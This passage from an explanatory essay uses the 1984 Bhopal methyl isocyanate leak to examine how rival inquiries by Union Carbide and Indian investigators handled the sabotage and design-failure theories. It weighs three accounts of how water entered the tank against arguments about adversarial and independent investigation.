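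Sagan's argument supports choosing additional inquiries carefully rather than having only one. Separate evidence addresses common-mode errors, and giving each inquiry a question that it alone must answer addresses shirking.

### Sabotage or bad design at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a storage tank at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The Indian government set up a scientific committee on 5 December under Srinivasa Varadarajan, the head of its main research council, and the state of Madhya Pradesh set up a judicial commission the next day, as CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) recounts. Union Carbide also sent its own team.

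The company reported first, announcing in March 1985 that 120 to 240 gallons of water had entered the tank "inadvertently or deliberately" and set off the reaction (Los Angeles Times, *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*). Methyl isocyanate gives off heat when it mixes with water, and the heat speeds up the reaction. The company later settled on sabotage as its explanation, and Kalelkar's *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988) presented its case to a conference of chemical engineers.

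The Indian scientists emphasised problems with the plant. *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985) examined how such a large leak could happen. A December 1985 news item, reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education (1985), quotes its conclusion that "insufficient caution in design", materials and instruments had contributed, along with the lack of a quick way to dispose of unstable chemicals.

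There are at least three theories of how the water got in:

- Workers were washing out some pipes, and the water ran into the tank by accident. EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* traces a route past clogged valves, through an isolation valve that did not seal, and along a connecting pipe to the tank.
- Someone deliberately attached a hose to the tank. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, everyone on shift at the time disputed this.
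- Water and other contaminants seeped in over many weeks, and the chemical slowly decomposed.

The washing theory depends on several faults having coincided. Sabotage would have taken only one person with a hose, but accepting that theory requires a reason to disbelieve the whole shift, some of whom had reasons to deny a mistake. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either theory.

Whether there was sabotage matters less than Union Carbide suggested. The company argued that no safety system can protect against deliberate sabotage, but the plant had equipment to limit a reaction whatever had caused it. The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes a refrigeration system to keep the chemical cold and slow any reaction with water, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. The refrigeration was not working that night, so the tank was warm whether or not a saboteur added the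 water.

Union Carbide also had reason to expect water to get in by accident. *Rethinking Bhopal*, which a campaign group hosts, describes a company safety survey of a similar unit in West Virginia from September 1984. The survey warned that a leak of cooling water could start a runaway reaction in a storage tank. Although it concerned a different plant, the survey undermines the idea that only malice could have caused the disaster.

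Bhopal fits Dewatripont and Tirole's argument about effort fairly well. Union Carbide had a strong incentive to find a cause outside its control, and it was still developing its case more than three years after the disaster. The Indian government was seeking damages from the company, so it had an equally strong incentive to look for faults in the plant. Together they probably raised more possible causes than either would have alone.

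The rivalry between Union Carbide and the Indian investigators did not eliminate false explanations, although their interests were sharply opposed. Neither side had full access to the other's information. Union Carbide's team complained that Indian investigators had stopped it from interviewing most of the employees directly, according to BTW Media, while the company had its own internal safety surveys. Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee fails in this situation. The sabotage theory also relied heavily on people's memories, which outsiders could not check the way they could test a valve.

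Sagan's common-mode error also applies, because every inquiry depended on the same damaged tank and the same few witnesses. In 2014, thirty years after the leak, the Loss Prevention Bulletin still printed the theories side by side. At most one of them is likely to describe the main route, so the others are false causes that competing inquiries failed to rule out over decades. If both sides had interviewed the night shift together in the first week and kept the same transcript, they would have had a better chance of ruling them out.
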